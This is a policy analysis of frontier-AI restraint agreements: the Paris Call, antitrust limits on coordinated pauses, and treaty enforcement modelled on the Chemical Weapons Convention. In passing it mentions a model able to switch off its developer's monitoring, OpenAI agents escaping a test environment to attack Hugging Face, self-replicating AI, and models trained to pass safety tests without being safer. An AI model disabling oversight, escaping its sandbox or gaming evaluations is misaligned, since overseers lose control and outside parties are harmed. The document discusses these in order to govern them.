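The count of six and ten is very probably right. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said on 10 November that his country had stayed out because it should not commit itself to a particular approach yet, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that the British prime minister joined the discussion, but mentions no signature.

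The nine states on the Dutch list are France, which hosted, and the eight whose leaders attended according to ABC Color, so whoever compiled the list probably listed the participants. That doesn't explain why Sakana AI is missing, though it may have signed late. Global News also counted Japan as an endorser, which Kihara's statement contradicts.

By the count of six governments and ten companies, only Mistral and Cohere have a home government that signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are American, Sakana AI is Japanese, Synthesia is British, Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian. The home governments of these eight companies are best placed to make them keep their word, but have not promised to do so. Several of these companies, such as Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video presenters, are also far from doing the kind of training run that a restraint agreement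 would cover.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), although US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The US government had already turned down a more modest French proposal. According to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, spent September and October asking the other G7 countries to form a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. She told the French Senate that every G7 country except the United States was ready to issue a joint statement, but Washington wanted to wait for its own assessment. An unnamed White House official called the plan vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy.

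Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a text with the US president but not the one in Paris. They may have been following Washington's lead, but if so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did not follow it.

The declaration is open to new signatories, but none seems to have joined by early December. Britain was still working separately on international standards, and planned to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda when it takes over the presidency in 2027.

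### Does either text restrain development?

Suppose a company has signed both texts, and its auditor finds during a training run that the new model can switch off the company's monitoring. The accord requires the board committee to make sure the company fixes the problem. The Paris Call requires the company to disclose the risk and to have a way of shutting the run down. Neither text requires it to shut the run down or to pause training until the problem is fixed. The Seoul commitments would have required it to stop if the finding put the model past one of the company's own thresholds and no safeguard could bring the risk back down.

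Both texts are therefore about disclosure and process, and neither restrains development. They are weaker as promises to stop than the Seoul commitments, which many of the same companies signed in 2024. The Paris Call praises those commitments for laying the groundwork but does not repeat their central promise.

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit that campaigns for binding limits on AI, said the Paris Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. Génération-NT's *IA hors de contrôle* describes an appeal that CeSIA helped launch in September 2025 for an international political agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. One proposed line would forbid AI systems that can copy themselves without human control. The Paris Call came out seven weeks before that deadline and contains no red lines.

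CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, written before the Paris meeting, argued for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends out inspectors. It opposed voluntary principles on the grounds that companies and governments would end up abandoning, evading or ignoring them. The record since Seoul gives that prediction some support. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, similarly told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement" but thought it would fail without regulators to follow it up.

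Neither Macron nor the companies seem to have answered CeSIA directly. The closest thing to a defence is Macron's interview with the newspaper *Les Echos*, published on the day of the meeting. According to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), he said that France and its partners were creating the beginning of frontier AI regulation, and that he would push for European rules and press the Americans and Canadians to follow. On this view, the declaration's lack of force matters less because binding laws will follow. This is plausible for Europe, but the United States had just declined to join even a G7 working group.

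Macron also said that companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before they put a model "in the hands of children". This was for a separate charter, due the next day, which OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to join. Requiring certification before release can hold a model back, and the Paris Call has no such rule for models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

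The best argument for both texts is that procedures can restrain people indirectly. A director who reads an auditor's warning and still approves the training run leaves a record, and may have to explain the decision to shareholders or a court. If a company publishes its test results in a standard format, a legislature can more easily write a limit based on them. These effects occur in other industries, but they depend on outsiders who can act on the information, and the accord gives outsiders no right to see it.

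### What political leaders asked for without the companies

On 21 September, seven weeks before the Paris Call, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which political leaders backed but no company signed. Hindustan Times (2026) counts 22 leaders behind it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Karadeglija counted 20 countries two days later. Part of the difference is that one of the 22, Ursula von der Leyen, leads the European Commission, not a country.

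The leaders want developers to be required to test their models before deployment. They also want independent evaluators to get enough access to judge the risks, and they attach none of the Paris Call's qualifications to this request. The same text asks UN members to explore a new international institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea.

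The Call for Control comes closer to restraint than the two company texts because it includes a compulsory step before release and a point at which governments would have to meet. But it is no more binding than the other two. It does not define the thresholds, and a meeting of states would not by itself stop a training run. Most of its demands also apply to parties other than its signatories. A leader who wants mandatory testing could propose it at home, but the United States and China, where it would matter most, were not on the list, and neither were Britain and France.

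The Paris Call cites the Call for Control but replaces the institution proposed there with the question of whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Canada, Finland and Norway signed both texts, so they accepted less in November than they had asked for in September.

The companies may not be to blame for the content of the Paris text. It contains the common testing standards and incident reporting that Amodei had requested at the Security Council, but the earlier Call for Control had asked for both too. France, which hosted the Paris meeting, had not signed the Call for Control. It also hoped the United States might join the Paris declaration, which made a proposal for a UN institution unlikely, since Trump had rejected global control of AI at the General Assembly.

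## May rival companies lawfully agree to hold back?

If the companies at the White House in September had also promised to stop any training run that passed an agreed risk level, each would have made that promise to its competitors as well as to President Trump. A restraint agreement with several companies as parties is therefore also an agreement among competitors to limit output. Rivals who agree to produce less can usually charge more, and competition law forbids most such agreements. Subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude would wait longer for a better model and might pay more for the old one. A restraint agreement does not automatically become lawful because a government also signs it.

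### The American, European and Chinese rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could be illegal per se, because it is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

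The choice between the two tests usually decides the case. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by an American law firm, contrasts a joint agreement to slow development with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second would be much easier to defend, but it would let every company keep racing. Loupia's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether a slowdown is a plain limit on output or an "ancillary restraint", a restriction that a lawful joint project needs in order to work. If the companies ran a joint testing programme and paused only when the testing required it, they could argue that the rule of reason applies.

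The companies might still lose in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, since a badly designed bridge endangers everyone who drives over it, not just the client who hired the engineer.

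Support from officials isn't a reliable defence either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set up a procedure for approving such schemes and the companies hadn't used it. Customers who win a Sherman Act case collect three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for per se offences. Given these penalties, a company's lawyers would probably advise against signing a pause even if they expected to win in court.

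In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and it specifically mentions limits on production and technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers held back a technology that protects the public, whereas an AI pause would hold back one that may endanger it. That difference would matter mainly under Article 101(3), which exempts an agreement if it meets four conditions:

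- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable.
- It leaves competition alive in a substantial part of the market.

The Commission applied this exemption in 1999 to nearly all the makers of washing machines sold in Europe, who had agreed to stop making the least energy-efficient ones. It counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings on customers' bills. This is the most encouraging precedent for an AI pause, because competitors gave up a whole class of products for the public's sake. But the Commission could measure the electricity saved, and the manufacturers continued to compete on everything else. AI companies would have to put a value on a catastrophe that hadn't happened. They would also have to act without advance approval, because companies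 have had to judge for themselves since 2004 whether they meet the four conditions.

China's Anti-Monopoly Law similarly forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict the development of new technology. Its exemptions cover common product standards and public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief. To use these exemptions, companies must show that their agreement doesn't severely restrict competition and that consumers share the benefits. The State Council, China's cabinet, can add exemptions, so Beijing could approve a pause fairly easily if it wanted one.

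### The coordinated pausing scheme of 2023

Much of the legal debate goes back to a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
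4. Researchers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Step 3 causes most of the legal trouble. If a Google model proved able to design a pathogen, OpenAI would have to stop work on a similar model that had not failed any test. Google's bad result would then keep a competing product off the market.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk in this, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. In the second version, the developers sign a contract with each other, and a court could hold that contract illegal per se. In the "mutual auditor" version, each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend,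 but the developers' promises still work together like a joint restraint. A set of contracts between rival developers and an international institute would resemble this version, so the institute's member states would need to authorise the contracts by law. The last version is a legal requirement to test and pause, which involves no agreement among the companies.

Felstead points out that a pause works better if companies commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove an unlawful agreement. Drafting alone can't solve this problem, since a pause vague enough to be safe in court would give each company little reason to trust the others.

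### From the July letter to the November essays

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". As quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Signing it did not commit anyone to slowing down, because the request was for the means to do so later.

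The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay he published on 12 September. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed three steps:

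1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that an employee has, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

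Only the second step is an agreement among competitors. For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment checks before its developer could continue. Companies might also limit computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that this might require "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

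Amodei's third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He compared the third level, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, to the American–Soviet treaties that capped missiles. The article objects, with good reason, that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

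Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis backed the essay's direction. Elon Musk's support was narrower. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

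China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei had given it some grounds, since he also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China in his essay.

On 30 November Amodei published a second part, which relied much more on legislation. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that Congress had passed no new laws in the 11 weeks since the first essay.

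### The lawsuit and the competition authorities

Nine days after Amodei's first essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The alleged harm is to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The plaintiffs will need more than a few chief executives agreeing with an essay. Altman endorsed an opinion and promised to let evaluators in, and neither is a promise to sell less. But companies can break Section 1 without a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that competitors could form an unlawful conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to join a common plan. If several companies now slowed down, a court might read Amodei's essay as the invitation. OpenAI has also said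 it spent several weeks working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those talks may be lawful, but the plaintiffs will want to know whether anyone discussed release dates.

Ferguson, at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave a milder response, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that on 17 September he said no company had asked for one. But AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, so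 some may have gone elsewhere or waited until after he spoke.

Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, said existing laws already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the antitrust division, argued that companies can make their own products safe without coordinating, and that the law doesn't forbid genuine safety work. He is right about testing and security, but he doesn't answer Anthropic's objection to stopping alone.

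### Six lawful routes

A company can always pause alone, and several did in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in August and held its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the most expensive stage of development, for its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move engineers to safety and security work. The company continued smaller experiments and said it would wait longer if security had not improved enough by January.

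The companies gave something up in these pauses, which are better evidence of willingness to stop than anything in the Seoul record. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when to start again. They are also lawful only because each company acted alone. If Anthropic's rivals accepted its June offer to pause when others did, the pause would no longer be clearly unilateral.

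Companies can also agree on safety standards while leaving each other free to decide what to build and when. For example, they could use the same test for bioweapons knowledge or warn each other about tricks that defeat their safeguards. Embedded evaluators fit here too, because each company can hire its own. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. A common standard carries more legal risk when companies agree not to release models that fail it.

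Companies can also consult the authorities in advance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, and Woodward said in September that they might update that guidance for AI. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to sue. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, opened an inquiry about replacements in February 2026 and had issued none by July. New guidance would help, but it would not bind state attorneys general or customers who sue, and the 2014 statement does not cover slowing development.

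The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about industrial supplies, offers stronger protection. Section 708 lets the president bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement if he finds a threat to national defence. The attorney general must also find that no approach less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the distribution of pandemic medical supplies. An agreement to withhold a product would be a more ambitious use of the power, and a president who has rejected a slowdown is unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

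Congress could instead write a new exemption, and the oil industry offers a useful precedent. After the 1973 embargo, governments agreed to share oil in a shortage, and in 1975 Congress gave American oil companies an antitrust defence for helping carry out the plan. An AI exemption could likewise protect only the steps an international agreement required. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a "ruse" and want safety talks without an exemption. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption would let the leading developers decide together how fast everyone competes. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but supports a narrow one with conditions.

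The remaining route is a limit imposed by law. Companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring, and Felstead considers a legal limit the cleanest solution. In his November essay, Amodei again asked for a government power to block unsafe models. He also asked for risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that large laboratories can absorb such costs but makers of small custom models cannot. Belfield answers this objection with a high computing threshold, which would exempt those small models.

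As of late November, American law was far from imposing such a limit. Tam's *United States* lists state laws that require safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, independent audits. Federal bills would go further and allow dangerous systems to be suspended, but Congress has passed none of them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

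American companies may lobby together for a limit, even one that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore ask Congress to impose a pause on both of them, even though they might not be allowed to agree to one themselves.

### A deal that includes Chinese firms

Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause include well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" stopping on the same terms. If OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek signed a pause in Geneva, they would be withholding products from customers in the United States, Europe and China. Competition law in each of these places can apply to agreements made abroad that affect its market, so one government's permission would not be enough.

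| Route | Can companies bind each other to pause? | Could Chinese firms take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pauses | No | Yes, each deciding alone |
| Safety standards only | No, but they can agree on tests | Probably, within export controls |
| Advance guidance | Only if the authorities accept it | Yes, with separate advice in each jurisdiction |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, with the president's approval | Very unlikely, and the defence covers only US law |
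| New exemptions | Yes, within their terms | Yes, if the United States, the EU and China each allow it |
| Limits imposed by law | They don't need to | Yes, through Chinese law |

Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries, so the waiver he wanted would not cover a deal with DeepSeek. His third step leaves dealing with China to governments. If both governments were willing, a treaty under which each state limits its own developers would bind American and Chinese firms without the firms having to promise each other anything.

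Even then, the limit should be in published law. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices and limiting exports. The makers said their government had required this, and China's commerce ministry confirmed it to the court. The trial court still awarded about $147 million against them in 2013, and the Supreme Court held in 2018 that American courts need not treat such a statement as conclusive. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for China's regulation of its own exporters. A Chinese developer that paused on private instructions from Beijing could face similarly long litigation. A treaty could prevent this by requiring each member to publish its limit as binding law and to protect foreign companies from domestic competition claims for obeying their own countries' limits.

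## How are companies bound if only states sign?

A treaty between states binds AI developers only through national implementation, so its effect depends on how well each government passes laws, inspects companies and punishes violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best working example. Chemical companies took part in the negotiations, but only states are parties to it. International inspectors have nonetheless been entering private chemical plants under the convention since the late 1990s.

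### From the treaty to the factory

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires every state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids states to do. Legal persons include companies. Each state must also make violations a crime and set up a National Authority, an office that deals with other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections.

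States began signing the Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. The United States ratified it that year, but the treaty itself placed no duties on American companies. Those came from Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which defines a "person" to include corporations and forbids any person to develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. Individuals who break this law can go to prison. A company can be fined up to twice its gross profits from the offence, and the president can take away its right to export. The government can also ask a court for an injunction to stop preparations for an offence. An AI statute would depend heavily on that power, because the government would need to act before a training run ends.

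Britain uses licences as well as penalties. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) explains that about 350 organisations report their chemical activities each year to the British National Authority, which passes the required declarations to the OPCW. Anyone who wants to make or keep the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, needs a licence, and 11 organisations received one in 2025. OPCW inspectors visited Britain five times that year. Three of the visits were to industrial sites, and none left an unresolved issue.

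A cap on AI training could work the same way. Developers would report their data centres and planned runs to a national office, and would need a licence for any run above the threshold. Licensing decisions would be harder, though. A chemist can identify a nerve agent in a sample, but tests cannot yet certify an AI system as safe, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues. A regulator could therefore justify refusing a licence more easily than granting one. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted one of the treaties in the review, would require developers to supply evidence of safety. Another researcher, Righetti, would look for tests that could convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. A licence fits Miotti and Wasil's approach better, because a run cannot start until the developer has satisfied the regulator.

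### Inspectors in a private plant

Before regular inspections of a plant begin, the OPCW and the government usually settle the procedure in a facility agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility agreements* (2024) defines this as a site-specific agreement between the US government and the OPCW, so the plant's owner is not a party. The owner can help officials prepare, observe the negotiations where feasible and comment on the text before it becomes final. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the Convention's middle category, the owner and the OPCW can agree that no facility agreement is needed. A company therefore has some influence over how inspectors behave on its premises, but this gives it no say over what the Convention prohibits.

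The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Schedule 2 Model Facility Agreement* limits an inspection to 96 hours unless both sides extend it. Inspectors have unimpeded access to the declared plant but only managed access to the rest of the site, and they can take away only the documents the government allows. If they take a chemical sample, they split it into at least four parts on request. One part is for analysis on the spot and another for possible analysis elsewhere. The government and the plant can keep one each, so a company that disputes a result can check it. In a data centre, the equivalent might be to give the inspectors, the government and the developer sealed copies of the same computing logs.

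An American owner can still refuse to let the inspectors in. Under the 1998 Act, a facility agreement may not limit the owner's right to withhold consent. According to US federal regulations (eCFR), the Commerce Department intends to seek a warrant if a plant has not agreed within four hours of receiving notice. The company is then in a dispute with its own government, which, unlike the OPCW, has courts and police.

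The U.S. Congress capped the fines for inspection violations at $25,000 each, with each day counting as a separate violation. Under that formula, an AI developer that unlawfully kept inspectors out for 60 days would owe at most $1.5 million, which would not deter it from finishing a valuable model.

The Act gives companies more generous terms on trade secrets. A company that believes an inspector leaked its secrets can sue the US government for compensation. If the company presents a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. If the government has to pay, it can try to recover the money abroad, and it must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the foreign individuals responsible. AI developers have even more reason to fear leaks, because a stolen copy of a model's weights gives the thief the whole product. Government compensation might make inspections acceptable to them even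 if they aren't parties to the agreement.

### What the home state owes the others

If a licensed private developer hides a training run from inspectors, that counts as its government's conduct only if the government directed or controlled it, under the general rules of state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. The state is still responsible for its own failures, such as never passing the required law or ignoring a warning.

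In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which later heard NORI's case, advised that a state sponsoring a mining company must take reasonable measures to make the company comply. If the state has done that and the company breaks the rules anyway, the state is not liable for the damage. Under a similar AI treaty, a home state with good laws and honest inspectors would owe nothing for the hidden run. Without a contract of their own with the developer, foreign governments could only press the home state to prosecute.

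Negotiators could close this gap by having each state guarantee that no run above the limit will take place on its territory. The home state would then be responsible for every violation, even if its regulators had been careful. That would give it more reason to inspect its companies thoroughly, but some governments might refuse to sign a guarantee that a single dishonest company could make them break.

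Even when a state is clearly at fault, the other members have limited remedies. They can retaliate by suspending some of their own duties towards it, or vote to suspend its rights within the treaty's organisation. OPCW members voted to suspend Syria's rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons, but they have never suspended a state's rights for failing to pass a statute.

### Four AI proposals that leave the signing to states

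The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Those two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, and companies would have no seats on it.

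Under the draft, nobody could train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Companies could keep using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but could not train another on that scale. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach many universities and small firms, and national regulators would probably have to supervise far more than 350 organisations.

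The coalition would also prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing. Governments would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. National law matters even more here, since a treaty between states can't by itself stop an individual researcher from testing an idea. The ban is also the most intrusive part of the proposal, and a democratic legislature might approve a cap on computing but reject limits on what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

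The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is less sweeping than MIRI's but has the same practical problem. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to build an equally capable model, so a fixed computing threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. Miotti and Wasil would have states review the threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest every couple of months. Parliaments can't amend statutes that often, so national laws would have to let a regulator change the threshold, as the EU's AI Act already does.

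*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes checking governments instead of companies. A new International AI Organisation would certify a country if its laws and enforcement met common standards. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A developer in an uncertified country would lose customers abroad even if it had done nothing wrong, so it would have a commercial reason to lobby for regulation at home. The scheme is weakest when applied to the United States, because if that country failed certification, other members would have to give up American AI that many of their businesses already depend on.

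*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) proposes how a limit should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap training compute, while some weaker AI powers stay outside. Companies are not parties, but he expects them to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the cap, whether or not doing so serves the condition's purpose. If the condition were a high score on a safety test, for example, developers might train their models to pass the test without making them safer. Finke recommends keeping the cap for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development can safely continue.

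He would also let a state withdraw after four months' notice, which is short compared with most treaties. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and a member might need to respond to a new one built by a non-member. National implementation makes a sudden exit less damaging, because a company's duty comes from its own country's statute. Unless the statute says otherwise, it remains in force until the legislature repeals it, although a government that had left the treaty might stop enforcing the statute.

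### What domestic law can already do

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European market, wherever it is based. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

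The Act comes with a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it, so it has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

Signatories of the safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise, and companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but a regulator can question those criteria and has the power to impose fines under the Act. It is less clear whether the Commission could halt a training run, because the Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

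California also gives legal force to promises that were once voluntary. Since January 2026, large frontier developers there have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised in its framework to pause and then carried on, the attorney general could sue. But the company could change the framework first, as long as it published its reasons.

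New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois audit requirement takes effect in 2028. All three states rely on disclosure and on the companies' own safety policies, and none caps training.

China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules, in force since August 2023, emphasize political content and exempt internal research. Chinese officials can therefore already hold back a product, but a restraint agreement would require them to act before a model is trained.

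The fastest government action of this kind was the June export-control directive that told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

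According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the directive covered only foreigners, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched the models off for everyone to make sure it complied. Anthropic probably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

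The directive limited who could use the models but did not restrict what Anthropic could train next. Foreign governments had no say in it, although their citizens lost access. Under a restraint agreement, the United States would have to use similar powers to limit AI development by its companies, for other countries' benefit as well as its own.

### Delay, protection and escape

The United States took years to put the Chemical Weapons Convention into practice. Its first declarations about its chemical industry were due in July 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing Act until October 1998. The necessary regulations appeared in the Federal Register (1999) on 30 December 1999, and officials expected inspections to begin in May 2000. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* reported "over two years of technical U.S. non-compliance".

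As a result, the OPCW moved some planned American inspections to companies in other countries, which caused resentment. According to the Acronym Institute, European countries received close to 60% of industry inspections in 1998. An AI agreement could hardly survive a similar delay. If Chinese developers had inspectors in their data centres for three years while American developers had none, the Chinese government would have good reason to suspect a trick. A treaty could prevent this by taking effect only once both countries had passed their laws. Legislating first is possible, since Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before the Convention entered into force.

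Some states never pass all the laws a treaty requires. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. By July 2025, 28 years after the Convention entered into force, 166 of them had reported implementing laws, and only 130 had laws covering all the basic measures. The 27 parties that had not reported implementing laws either had none or had not told the OPCW about them, and only nine of the 27 answered that year's questionnaire. States supply these figures themselves, so the true numbers may be somewhat different. For frontier AI, which states lacked laws would matter more than how many did. Delays in a hundred countries without a large data centre could do little harm, but the lack of one American statute could leave most of the leading developers unregulated.

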